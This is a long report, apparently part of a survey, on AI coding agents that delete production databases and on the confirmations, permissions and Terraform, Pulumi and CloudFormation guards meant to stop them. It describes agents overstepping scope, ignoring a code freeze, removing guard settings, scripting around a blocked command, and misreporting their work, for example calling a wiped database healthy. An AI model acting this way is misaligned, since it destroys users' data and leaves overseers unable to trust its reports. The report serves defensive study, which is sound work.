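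The evidence is better for a different accident, involving `prisma migrate diff`. The command compares two versions of a schema and may need a shadow database, an empty scratch database in which it replays the project's migrations. Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run and, according to Madden, doesn't prompt. If someone mistakenly gives it a real database's address in place of the shadow database's, it wipes the real database.

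Wisp, a blogging software company, lost its production database this way in 2026. Its report, *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, reconstructs the accident from the agent's saved session and the database's internal records. Claude Code was working in a project folder that contained production credentials with full owner rights, left over from an earlier debugging session. Just before running the command, it wrote that it would do "Read-only checks only", then gave the production address as both the database to inspect and the shadow database. Afterwards, it reported that production was "completely healthy" and that it had changed nothing. The first user to log in to the empty database got a new account 72 seconds after the command ran.

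The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records a similar case from late July, when an agent running Claude Opus 5 reportedly wiped all 22 tables of a personal project. The developer, who had given the agent access to production, later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. The entry relies on the developer's Reddit post. The case matches one Madden describes, so the two shouldn't count as separate cases.

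Two Railway customers also reported losing production databases because of a mistaken shadow database URL. *Production Data Loss* (yura250292, 2026) describes a loss on 22 May, and *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake* describes one at a live business that had no automatic backups.

These accidents are hard to prevent with a guard based on consent. Wisp's agent mistook the command for a read-only one, so it had no reason to ask permission. If the developer had asked what it was about to do, it would probably have answered honestly but incorrectly. A force flag wouldn't have helped either, because there was no refusal to override.

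A check more like Git's lease could have caught Wisp's mistake. The agent gave the same address for the database to inspect and the database to wipe, and a program can compare two addresses regardless of who supplied them or why. Prisma's documentation warns users against this, as Madden notes, but the command ran anyway.

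## What experiments show about agents and warnings

A typed confirmation or a forced delay makes a person look again, until they have seen it so many times that they stop noticing it. A coding agent can get past it easily even the first time, because it only has to make one more tool call.

The extra call adds text to the model's context. If the tool prints "This will permanently delete orders-prod", the model may respond by stopping, asking the developer or trying something safer. With an agent, the prompt protects the database only if its wording changes what the model does next. In 2026 several research teams tested how agents behave when a request is vague, when a mistake would be costly, or when someone has written down a limit or a warning.

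### Repeated attempts

Even a warning that usually works becomes less reliable if an agent meets it more than once. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a warning stops the shop's agent from deleting orders-prod on 90% of attempts, and suppose each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that the warning stops all n attempts is 0.9 multiplied by itself n times, so:

chance that at least one attempt gets through = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

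| Attempts | Warning that stops 90% | Permission denial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 41% | 0% |
| 10 | 65% | 0% |
| 20 | 88% | 0% |

The zeros for a permission denial hold only while the agent can't change the policy or find a stronger credential.

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. An agent that reads the warning and gives up may never try again. If the same agent always reacted the same way, the risk would stay at 10% however many attempts it made. But an agent can learn from each refusal and propose a better command, which would make later attempts more likely to succeed. Independence is a more reasonable assumption if ten developers each ask their own agent to do a similar job once.

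### Acting on vague instructions

Ji and colleagues published a benchmark called UnderSpecBench in July 2026 to measure what agents do when an instruction leaves something out. It has 69 families of DevOps (releasing and running software) tasks, such as deleting stale branches, rolling back a release and silencing an alert. The researchers based each family on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the documented behaviour of a tool.

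They wrote 32 versions of the request for each family, varying three things:

- how clearly the user states the action, at four levels
- how precisely the user identifies the target, at four levels, from a full and unique name to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several candidates
- the blast radius, at two levels, with the work either on a contained system or on a shared or production system where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it

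That makes 2,208 requests. Only the wording changed between versions; the files, tools and correct action stayed the same. The agents worked in isolated containers with confirmations switched off. Afterwards, a program compared the system's final state with its starting state. A run counted as a safe success only if the agent did what the user intended and nothing else. In every other run where the agent acted, it had changed the wrong object, gone further than necessary, or both.

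The table shows the results for the clearest and vaguest targets and for the two levels of blast radius. It combines all five configurations of agent and model that the researchers tested. The last three columns cover only runs in which the agent acted. The last two of these columns overlap because one action can involve both mistakes.

| Wording of the request | Agent acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Went too far |
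|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target fully named | 70.9% | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Target ambiguous | 59.5% | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Low stakes | 65.5% | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| High stakes | 64.0% | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

Higher stakes barely changed whether the agents acted or how well they did. The combined figures are weighted towards one configuration that nearly always acted, but the results for each configuration show a similar pattern. Under high stakes, the largest drop in how often a configuration acted was five percentage points, and one configuration acted slightly more often.

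Making the target ambiguous had a much larger effect. The agents acted somewhat less often, but when they did act, they were usually wrong. In the logs, they picked a plausible object from the surrounding files instead of checking which one the user meant. A prompt to type the object's name wouldn't catch this mistake. Even when the target was fully named, almost a third of the runs in which the agent acted went wrong, mostly because the agent did more than necessary.

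In the study, 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs violated at least one boundary. The abstract gives the range as 55.8% to 67.8% of "runs", but the tables show that those percentages count only runs in which the agent acted.

How often the agents went too far also depended on the type of system. On tasks that change one contained object, such as a branch or a build file, they did so in 14% to 38% of all runs, depending on the category. The rate was 60% for deployment and traffic control and 77% for infrastructure and monitoring, although the researchers treat the 77% figure as a trend because it is based on few tasks. In those two categories, the agents worked through shared mechanisms that affect more than the named target.

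Suppose the shop's developer asks the agent to make debug logs expire sooner, and the agent edits a setting that covers all logs. The logging service would later delete records the shop needed. A confirmation prompt attached to the delete command would never appear, because nobody ran that command.

UnderSpecBench varied the user's request but not the messages that tools return, so no agent met a confirmation dialog. Agents largely ignored signs of danger in the request, but a warning just before the deletion might affect them more or less than those signs did. Four of the five configurations also used small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, and larger models may take more account of the stakes.

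### When agents ask

The agents in UnderSpecBench often stopped and asked, and the next table shows how often this happened in each configuration. The column for acted runs is the share of all runs in which the agent overstepped, divided by the share in which it acted. OpenCode is an open-source coding agent that can run different companies' models.

| Agent and model | Acted | Overstepped, all runs | Overstepped, acted runs | Asked the user |
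|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |

Haiku asked more than 20 times as often as DeepSeek and overstepped in far fewer runs. But when Haiku did act, it went wrong about as often as DeepSeek, so its advantage came from acting less, not from choosing targets more accurately. Acting less also meant that Haiku completed fewer tasks safely, about 20% of all runs compared with 36.8% for DeepSeek.

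How often an agent asked also depended on the harness. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex, its maker's own product, as in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model a more obvious way to ask a question, but they didn't test this separately. They used another model to decide whether an agent's final message was a question, and a person who checked 100 of those decisions agreed with 85.

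Agents asked the user more often as the target became less clear, but the stakes had a much weaker effect. In Claude Code, Haiku asked in 42.0% of low-stakes runs and 47.1% of high-stakes runs. The researchers attribute the difference to missing information. When the target is ambiguous, the agent can see several candidates and ask which one the user means. A high-stakes request may be dangerous, but it has no obvious missing detail for the user to supply.

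If this carries over to messages from tools, a message like Prisma's, which requires the agent to establish whether the database holds real customer data, should work better than "Are you sure?", which gives it nothing specific to find out. The developer can tell the agent whether the data is real. But Ji and colleagues didn't test such messages, and an agent that is confident of the answer may still not ask the developer.

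The researchers advise users to name the exact resource and to keep human approval in place for high-stakes systems. They also recommend that the operating system block the most destructive operations, because better models and better harnesses both depend on the agent's cooperation.

### Stating limits in the request

Some evidence suggests that it helps when users write down what an agent may touch. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied cases where an agent given a harmless request does more than the user authorised. In one scenario, a user asks for a quick tidy-up of a folder that holds two junk files, two project files and ".env.old", the only copy of the production passwords. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files, whereas a careful agent would have deleted the junk and asked about the rest.

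The researchers named their benchmark Overeager-Gen. In a first experiment, they gave Claude Code 76 scenarios, each in two forms that differed only in whether the request included a "Scope of consent" section. This section set out what the agent was allowed to do. Without it, the share of runs with overreach rose from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7, and from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6.

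This is the clearest sign in these studies that written limits can restrain an agent. The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers picked the 76 scenarios by hand, and when they also randomly varied the style of the request, the files and other features, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. The section also came from the user at the start of the task and stated the limits explicitly, whereas a tool's warning comes late and usually describes a danger, not what the user has authorised.

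The full benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs across four coding agents. Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source agent. Qu and colleagues attribute the gap to OpenHands asking before it continues. If they are right, a pause built into the harness affected overreach more than any difference between models.

A follow-up study, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), complicates that explanation. It tested the same four agents with five models, running each combination 500 times. This time OpenHands overreached most often, in 36.2% of runs on average and in 42.8% with Sonnet 4.6.

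The two studies measured overreach differently. SNARE counts a run as overreach if the agent leaves behind or removes any file it wasn't asked to, even if the user wouldn't have minded. It also adds small pressures to the requests and spends extra runs on the kinds of scenario that have already produced overreach. These differences applied to all four agents, so they don't by themselves explain why OpenHands moved from lowest to highest, though some agents may leave more stray files than others. Together, the two results are a poor basis for preferring any one product. SNARE does support the broader point that the harness matters, since the harness accounted for 56% of the explained variation in overreach and the model for 21%.

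### Warnings left in the project

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, came closer to testing warnings. They placed 13 models in realistic software projects and judged them by the commands they ran and the state in which they left the project. Their 716 tasks fall into three groups:

- In 289 tasks, someone has hidden malicious instructions in the project's files or in the output of a tool.
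- In 186 tasks, nothing is malicious, but the agent can choose a risky shortcut. It might reset a whole database when a small change would do, or bypass a confirmation check.
- In 241 tasks, the request looks reasonable, but a README file, a code comment or a setting shows that carrying it out directly would be unsafe.

In a task from the last group, the developer might ask the agent to run the shop's reset script when there is a note in the same folder with a warning that the script currently points to production. A safe agent would find the note, hold off on running the script and tell her about the warning.

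Models caused harm in 82.5% of runs where the project contained a warning, compared with 70.1% of runs with malicious instructions and 68.3% of runs with risky shortcuts. These figures exclude runs in which the model failed at the task or refused without good reason. Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall, causing harm in 54.7% of runs, but this rose to 63.1% where the project contained a warning. The group with warnings was still the hardest when the researchers repeated 100 of the tasks in three harnesses.

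The result shows that agents often go ahead even when the information they need is within reach. It does not show that the warnings made things worse, because the three groups contain different tasks, and Hu and colleagues designed the last group so that following the request directly would be harmful. A fairer test would compare the same task with and without the note. A note in a README is also easier to miss than a message that appears in response to a command.

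Some models recognised the problem and stopped only after they had done the damage. This happened in 9.0% of Opus 4.6's harmful runs and 7.4% of GPT-5.4's. Stopping at that point may leave time to restore a file from a backup, but it is too late to prevent a permanent deletion.

### The Replit deletion and other reports

The best-known case of an agent ignoring a written limit involves Replit, whose agent builds and runs software for users. In July 2025, the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports that the agent ran unauthorised commands. Qu and colleagues, citing the AI Incident Database, put the loss at 1,206 records about executives and at least 1,196 about companies.

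The freeze was an instruction, and the agent evidently still had the access it needed to delete the data. If the freeze had also removed the agent's permission to write to the database, the same commands would have failed. One incident can't show how often agents disobey such an instruction, but it does show that a freeze needs technical enforcement if breaking it would be disastrous.

Al Hasan and Biswas looked for similar failures in 16,586 GitHub issues about AI coding tools. They confirmed 547, of which 134 involved destructive operations and 100 involved an agent bypassing access controls or permission limits. An issue could count in both groups. In one confirmed issue, a user reported telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code". The agent changed a configuration file anyway, which stopped the system from starting, and then wrongly claimed to have undone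 the change.

These reports show how things go wrong but can't give a failure rate, because people file issues when something breaks and nobody counted the sessions in which an agent respected the same kind of instruction.

### Harm in successful tasks

An agent can cause damage without treating its action as dangerous. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VERIHARM-BENCH*, tested this with 150 shell-scripting tasks. One task asks for a script that adds the contents of a source file to another file and renumbers the lines, without adding the same lines again if it is run more than once. The agent completes the task, but it prevents duplicates by emptying the source file, which the user never asked it to change.

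The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. On average, the models completed 95.1% of the tasks, but only 37.0% without the harm the researchers were checking for. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 44.7% completed safely, and Opus 4.8 did worst, with 26.7%.

These rates are a poor guide to ordinary work because Chen and colleagues built the benchmark from tasks that had already led an agent to cause harm. One model made small changes to existing tasks until a weaker agent both completed the task and caused harm, and the researchers kept the best 150 of 1,046 examples. Human reviewers rejected 16% of a sample of 25 as unrealistic or badly tested. The results are still informative about stronger models, which caused harm on many of the same tasks as weaker ones.

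An agent that empties a file as part of a script may never trigger a deletion guard. Many tools have no prompt for overwriting a file, and the agent has no reason to add one if it thinks the script is correct. Wisp's agent was in a similar position when it wiped a database with a command it had described as read-only.

The next table compares the four benchmarks. Their percentages measure different things, so a higher figure doesn't mean one set of agents was less safe than another.

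| Benchmark | What the agents faced | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overeager-Gen | 500 harmless requests, with files or data that the agent should leave alone | Six models across four coding agents | Overreach in 0.2% to 27.7% of runs, depending on agent and model |
| SNARE | Similar requests, with extra runs where overreach was most likely | Five models in each of the same four agents | Overreach in 19.5% of 10,000 runs, ranging from 4.8% to 57.2% |
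| SABER | 716 projects with malicious text, a risky shortcut or an overlooked warning | 13 models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Harm in 54.7% to 84.7% of counted runs |
| VeriHarm-Bench | 150 tasks on which weaker agents had already caused harm | Opus 4.8, Opus 5, GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.1% completed, but only 37.0% safely |

### Results from OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies test their own models before release and publish results in documents called system cards. In the September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work. These include causing data loss, making unauthorised transactions and getting around controls.

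According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal Codex tasks, and Astra produced roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. The flags cover misbehaviour in general, so they don't show how much deletion fell.

Another experiment tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI built the test in response to an incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, went beyond its target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra.

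That test is relevant to guards because a refused deletion can also leave an agent with a task it can't finish. If Astra's result carried over to refused deletions, the model would report the refusal and stop looking for a way around it. But the test is OpenAI's own and covers one type of situation. A score of zero there doesn't rule out overreach elsewhere, especially when the agent treats its actions as allowed by its instructions.

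Anthropic found that reckless and destructive actions were substantially less common in Claude Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7. This is compatible with Opus 4.8's poor result on VeriHarm-Bench, because a model can improve on its predecessor and still fail tasks chosen for being hard to do safely. In a later card, for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals.

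These comparisons are encouraging, and the models are newer than most of those in the academic studies. But a developer deciding whether to give an agent access to orders-prod needs to know how often the agent would delete the wrong thing in her own setting, and she can't work that out from a reduction compared with last year's model.

### Testing a typed confirmation directly

The evidence on typed confirmations is indirect, because none of the studies above reports an experiment that required agents to type a resource's name before deleting it. The evidence comes from studies of warnings in project files, limits that users write in advance and requests that mention production.

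One of Anthropic's methods could fill the gap. According to *Claude Code*, a page of notes on the company's tests of its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic collected real sessions in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files or forcing a change in Git. It stopped each session just before that action and had models continue from there. Another model then judged whether the next action was destructive.

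A researcher could insert a guard at the same point. In some copies of a session, the tool would delete the resource without confirmation. In others, it would require the agent to type "y", the resource's name, or the name after showing how many records the deletion would destroy. Comparing the copies would show how many deletions each prompt prevented.

The test would also need sessions in which the deletion was correct, just as Bravo-Lillo and colleagues needed a genuine publisher as well as a fake one. Without them, the test couldn't show whether a prompt stopped mistaken deletions more often than correct ones or just made the agent delete less.

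## Terraform's prevent_destroy and other guards kept in configuration files

Infrastructure-as-code tools let a team mark a resource in its configuration files so that the tool stops with an error instead of deleting it. This guard is stricter than a warning because typing "yes" doesn't get past the error. But the mark is only a line of text, so a coding agent, which routinely edits files, could remove it.

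### How Terraform decides what to delete

Terraform, made by HashiCorp, calls a team's set of files the configuration, and each resource has its own block in it. The block for the shop's database might look like this, with some settings left out:

```hcl
resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
  identifier     = "orders-prod"
  engine         = "postgres"
  instance_class = "db.t3.medium"

  lifecycle {
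    prevent_destroy = true
  }
}
```

Terraform's name for this database is "aws_db_instance.orders", and AWS's name is "orders-prod". Terraform keeps a state file that links each block to a real object. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains that early prototypes relied on tags, which are labels stored with the resources, instead of a state file. HashiCorp gave that up because some resources and some cloud providers don't support tags.

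Terraform compares the configuration with the state to work out what to change. The table follows the rules in HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*:

| In the configuration | In the state | What Terraform does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Creates the resource |
| Yes, with new settings | Yes | Updates the resource, or deletes and re-creates it if the service can't make the change in place |
| No | Yes | Deletes the resource |

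Before Terraform compares the configuration with the state, it normally fetches the current settings of every resource in the state from the cloud service. It doesn't look for resources missing from the state, so if the state file is empty, Terraform plans to create every resource in the configuration, even if all of them are already running. If the state file lists resources that the developer doesn't realise are in it, a command to delete everything will delete those too.

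By default, the state is a file in the folder where someone runs Terraform. HashiCorp recommends that teams store it remotely so everyone works from the same copy. Remote storage can also lock the state while one person makes changes.

`terraform plan` lists the proposed changes, and `terraform apply` makes them. Normally `apply` shows its plan and waits for approval. The `-auto-approve` flag skips the approval. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, Terraform ignores the flag when the user passes in a saved plan, because passing the plan already counts as approval.

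### Three ways to delete a protected database

Terraform rejects any plan that would delete orders-prod as long as the `prevent_destroy` line is still in the configuration. The line protects against only some ways of deleting it.

Suppose the developer adds a line to the block to encrypt the database's storage. RDS can encrypt a database only when it creates one, so Terraform would have to delete orders-prod, along with every order in it, and create an empty, encrypted database in its place. With `prevent_destroy` on, Terraform rejects the plan and nothing changes. HashiCorp recommends the rule to guard against accidentally replacing something that is hard to reproduce.

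Now suppose she runs `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything the configuration manages. Terraform rejects this too and deletes nothing, even if the configuration also contains 30 disposable test servers. In *Destruction plan on Terraform Cloud*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, one user had expected the command to skip the protected resource and delete the rest. Someone who only wants to delete the test servers therefore has a reason to remove the `prevent_destroy` line.

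Finally, suppose she removes the whole block from the file and runs `terraform apply`. The state still lists orders-prod but the configuration doesn't, so Terraform plans to delete it. Removing the block also removed the `prevent_destroy` line, and Terraform doesn't record that rule in the state. Terraform therefore shows the deletion in its plan without raising an error, and it deletes the database if someone approves the plan or has passed `-auto-approve`.

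HashiCorp documents this limit and provides a way to make Terraform stop managing a resource without deleting it. But people who remove a block don't always mean to delete anything. An agent tidying the configuration might remove a file that looks unused, or rename the block from "orders" to "orders_db". Unless the agent also tells Terraform about the new name, Terraform treats the rename as deleting one database and creating another. The `prevent_destroy` line in the renamed block protects only the new database.

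`prevent_destroy` also accepts only a literal value, such as `true`, so a team that uses the same files for test and production can't protect the database only in production. The team has to protect both, protect neither or keep separate files.

Anyone who can edit and apply the configuration can remove `prevent_destroy`. An agent with both abilities doesn't need a stronger credential or anyone's approval. It may remove the guard without meaning to bypass a safeguard, since deleting a line that causes an error is an ordinary step in fixing a program. `prevent_destroy` is still useful when an agent hasn't noticed that its change would replace a database, because the agent learns this from the error before any data is lost.

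### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses on data and machine learning. On 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the club's course platform, including a database with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev described how it happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

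He wanted to move a new project's website to AWS. Claude Code advised him to keep it separate from the course platform. He added it to the platform's Terraform configuration anyway, to reuse the platform's private network and save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

At about 10 p.m. he let the agent run `plan` and `apply` on a new computer. He thought the state file was in remote storage, but it was on his old computer. Without it, Terraform planned to create everything in the configuration from scratch. He recalled in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, that he expected five or six new resources and the plan contained about a hundred. He was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission checks, so it began applying the plan while he was still wondering about the number. By the time he stopped it, Terraform had duplicated some of the production resources.

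Grigorev asked the agent to use AWS's command-line tool to find the duplicates and delete only those. According to the interview, he told it not to touch production and to show him the list first. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder, including the state file, from his old computer and pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the two sets of resources. Without Grigorev noticing, the agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the older one, which described the real course platform.

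The agent then proposed switching to `terraform destroy`, because Terraform had created the duplicates and removing them with Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". The proposal would have been reasonable with the state file from an hour earlier. Grigorev thought it made sense and let the command run. It deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the rest of the production system. He found out when he tried to open the course platform and it was down.

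Grigorev wasn't worried at first, because RDS took a snapshot every night. But the snapshots were missing from the console as well. AWS support confirmed that the request was to delete everything. He later attributed the loss to how AWS treats backups when a customer deletes a database, but the options in the RDS console show that it depends on the settings in the deletion request.

Around midnight, he upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. Luckily, AWS staff found a snapshot on their side that he could no longer see or access through any ordinary route. About 24 hours after the deletion, AWS restored the snapshot, which had 1,943,200 rows in one table alone.

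### What would have stopped it

Several guards were missing that night, and some would have worked better than others:

| Missing guard | Would it have stopped the deletion? |
|---|---|
| State file in remote storage | Probably. The new computer would have used the right state, and Terraform would have created no duplicates to clean up. |
| Separate Terraform project for the new site | Probably. Destroying the new site's resources would have left the course platform alone. |
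| Grigorev reading the final plan | Probably. The list would have included the production database and network. |
| `prevent_destroy` on the database | At first. Terraform would have refused the whole command. |
| RDS deletion protection | For the database, at first. Terraform could still have deleted other parts of the platform. |
| Backups outside RDS and Terraform | No, but he could have restored the data without AWS's help. |

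The refusals might not have prevented the deletion. Terraform had used the same configuration for the duplicates and the originals, so a duplicate database would have had the same `prevent_destroy` line as the real one. Grigorev and the agent both believed they were deleting duplicates, so they might have assumed that an error about a protected database came from a leftover setting, removed the setting, and tried again. The error would have helped only if they had checked which database it referred to.

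Claude Code's approval prompts could also have interrupted the command, but some users skip them to save time, as Nolan (2026) notes in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*. Grigorev had skipped them too, but he still saw the proposal to run `terraform destroy` and did not object. He needed to see the list of resources, because an approval prompt that showed only the command would have repeated a proposal he had already accepted.

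Afterwards, he turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, moved the state file to remote storage and set up backups that don't depend on the database or Terraform. He acknowledged that someone can still remove both protections from the command line, but wrote that they "add friction and prevent accidental, destructive actions". The protections do little to stop an agent whose credential lets it turn them off.

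The more important change may be that agents no longer run his Terraform commands. He now generates a plan, reads it and runs the commands himself.

### Similar guards in other tools

Terraform uses plug-ins called providers to turn planned changes into requests to a particular cloud service. Google's provider has its own guard, `deletion_protection`, which covers resources, such as databases, where a mistake could permanently destroy data. Google Cloud's *Deletion behaviors* advises the provider's developers to turn it on by default because the benefit to users outweighs the inconvenience.

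Terraform records `deletion_protection` in its state, unlike `prevent_destroy`. To delete a database in Cloud SQL, Google's counterpart to RDS, the user must first apply a change that sets `deletion_protection` to false in the state, and then delete the database. Pulumi's *gcp.sql.DatabaseInstance* (2026) describes the same two steps for Pulumi users.

A newer setting, `deletion_policy`, extends the idea to nearly all of Google's resources. Its standard values are:

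- **PREVENT:** the provider refuses to delete the resource.
- **ABANDON:** Terraform stops managing the resource but leaves it running.
- **DELETE:** the provider deletes the resource. This is the usual default.

According to Google Cloud's *Deletion policy*, both `terraform apply` and `terraform destroy` fail if they would delete a resource whose deletion policy in the state is PREVENT. Removing the resource's block from the configuration doesn't change that value, so this guard covers the case that `prevent_destroy` misses. However, the provider checks the value when it is about to delete the resource, after Terraform has made its plan. The plan can look acceptable, and Terraform may already have changed or deleted other resources when the error appears.

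Some of Google's deletion settings exist only in Terraform, so they don't affect requests made outside it. Others correspond to a flag that the cloud service stores and enforces.

A post on HashiCorp's forum, *How to prevent google_sql_database_instance to be replaced*, shows how a user can misread the refusal. Every time the user applied a change, Terraform also tried to replace the Cloud SQL database. The guard blocked the replacement with an error that ended "Set it to false to proceed with instance deletion". The user didn't want to delete anything and asked how to get rid of the message. Following that instruction would have removed the message by letting Terraform delete the database.

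An agent told to "fix the deployment error" would be in the same position. The error message includes the name of the setting that makes the error go away, much like the Prisma messages that recommended `--force`. The user's real problem was that the configuration differed from the running database, so Terraform planned to replace the database. Remedies include correcting the configuration and using Terraform's `ignore_changes` rule, which makes Terraform ignore differences in chosen settings.

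#### Pulumi's protect option

Developers using Pulumi describe resources in an ordinary programming language. Setting the `protect` option on a resource makes any deployment that would delete it fail. Resources grouped under a protected one inherit the option unless the program overrides it, so one line can protect a database and everything grouped under it. According to Pulumi's *Resource option*, the user has to unprotect a resource before an update can delete it, either in the program or with a command that edits the state.

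Pulumi stores a resource's protection in its state, so deleting the resource's code doesn't remove the protection. But the program takes priority if it still includes the resource, and Pulumi warns that the next run will remove protection set only in the state. An agent could therefore remove the protection in one run by deleting the `protect` option from the program, then delete a database in the next, though someone could notice between the two runs.

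#### CloudFormation's DeletionPolicy

CloudFormation is AWS's infrastructure-as-code service. It creates a group of resources, called a stack, from a template. Each resource in the template can have a `DeletionPolicy`, which determines what happens to it when someone deletes the stack or removes the resource from the template.

CloudFormation's DeletionPolicy determines what happens to a resource when its stack is deleted, but it doesn't refuse the deletion. With Retain, CloudFormation deletes the rest of the stack and leaves the resource running. With Snapshot, it takes a snapshot and then deletes the resource. RetainExceptOnCreate works like Retain but lets CloudFormation clean up after a failed creation. AWS's *DeletionPolicy attribute* lists the default as Delete for most resources and Snapshot for RDS databases.

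One advantage of Retain with agents is that the command succeeds, so the agent has no error to work around, and the data is still there. But the retained database still costs money, and CloudFormation no longer manages it. If someone later asks an agent to remove unused resources, the database could look unused because it belongs to no stack.

`DeletionPolicy` also doesn't apply when CloudFormation replaces a resource. If the developer changes a setting that forces a new database, CloudFormation deletes the old one even if its policy is `Retain`. AWS's *UpdateReplacePolicy attribute* describes a separate setting for that case, and a team that wants to keep its data has to set both.

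The next table shows what each guard does when someone tries to delete orders-prod in each of the three ways described earlier. The rows for Google's provider and Pulumi apply when the protection is already in the state.

| Guard | Change that forces a replacement | Deleting everything | Removing the resource from the file | What lifts the guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terraform's `prevent_destroy` | Refused | Refused | Database deleted | Editing the file |
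| Google's `deletion_protection` | Refused | Refused | Refused | Setting it to false and applying the change |
| Pulumi's `protect` | Refused | Refused | Refused | Turning the option off, or editing the state |
| CloudFormation's Retain | Old database deleted | Database kept | Database kept | Editing the template |

Google's and Pulumi's guards are harder to remove by accident than `prevent_destroy`, because deleting a block isn't enough. Removing them deliberately is not much harder, since an agent that can edit the files and apply changes can do everything in the last column.

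### Taking the decision away from the agent

To stop an agent from lifting these guards, a team has to let it propose changes but not apply them. Teams commonly do this with a pipeline, a program on a server that runs a fixed series of steps whenever someone proposes a change. The agent edits the configuration on its own branch. The pipeline produces a plan, runs any automatic checks and waits for a person's approval. It then applies the change with a credential that the agent doesn't have.

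Atlantis, a tool Grigorev mentioned to Rootly, works this way. He called the approach good practice but decided against it because he works alone and would be approving his own runs. He also argued that keeping an agent away from production is better than blocking particular commands. He recalled a post about an agent that couldn't run a blocked deletion command, so it wrote a script that did the same thing. The story is second-hand, but it fits how an agent's loop handles a refusal.

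#### Reviewing changes and plans

A team can require a person to review every change to the configuration before the pipeline applies it, and GitHub can enforce this. The reviewer would see that the agent had removed `prevent_destroy` or a whole database block. But the text doesn't always show how serious a change is. For example, turning on encryption adds only one line, and only the plan shows that Terraform would replace the database.

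Reviewing the configuration would also have missed the final mistake at DataTalks.Club, because the deletion didn't depend on a change to the configuration. The agent had swapped the state file, so an ordinary command run with the same configuration files had a different result. The reviewer therefore needs to see the plan, and the pipeline needs to apply only that plan.

#### Policy checks

A program can check every plan for deletions, which people can miss when a plan is long. HashiCorp's policy tool, Sentinel, lets an organisation write rules that a run must pass, such as one that rejects any plan to delete a production database.

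A rule that requires every database block to contain `prevent_destroy` catches an agent that removes the line, but not one that removes the whole block. With the block gone, the configuration has no database left to check, so the rule passes and Terraform deletes the database. A rule that looks for deletions in the Terraform plan catches this deletion, whatever the configuration contains.

Pulumi's policies can check whether a resource has `protect` turned on, according to Pulumi's *Interface PolicyResourceOptions*. Requiring `protect` makes more sense than requiring Terraform's `prevent_destroy`, because Pulumi keeps the protection in its state after someone removes the resource's code.

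A policy also has to be stored where the agent can't change it. If the policy is in the same repository as the configuration and the pipeline runs whatever version it finds there, an agent could edit both together. In HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, policies belong to the whole organisation, which groups them into sets and chooses where each set applies, according to a copy of the API description in *Terraform.swagger.json converted*. HCP Terraform also has "soft mandatory" policies, which some users can override. An agent's account shouldn't have that permission, or the agent could override the policy itself, just as it can answer a confirmation prompt.

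#### HCP Terraform's setting for destroy plans

HCP Terraform stores state and runs Terraform in workspaces, each of which manages one set of resources. Every workspace has an "Allow destroy plans" setting. When it is off, nobody can queue a plan to destroy everything the workspace manages. According to a reply in *Destruction plan on Terraform Cloud*, the setting also applies to a `terraform destroy` typed on a laptop if the command runs through the service.

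HashiCorp's *Workspaces API reference* lists the setting as on by default, so a team has to turn it off to get any protection. Turning it off would have suited Grigorev's situation, where the agent proposed destroying everything at once. But the setting covers only destroy plans. If an agent mistakenly removes the orders-prod block from the configuration, the plan that deletes orders-prod is an ordinary plan, and the setting doesn't block it.

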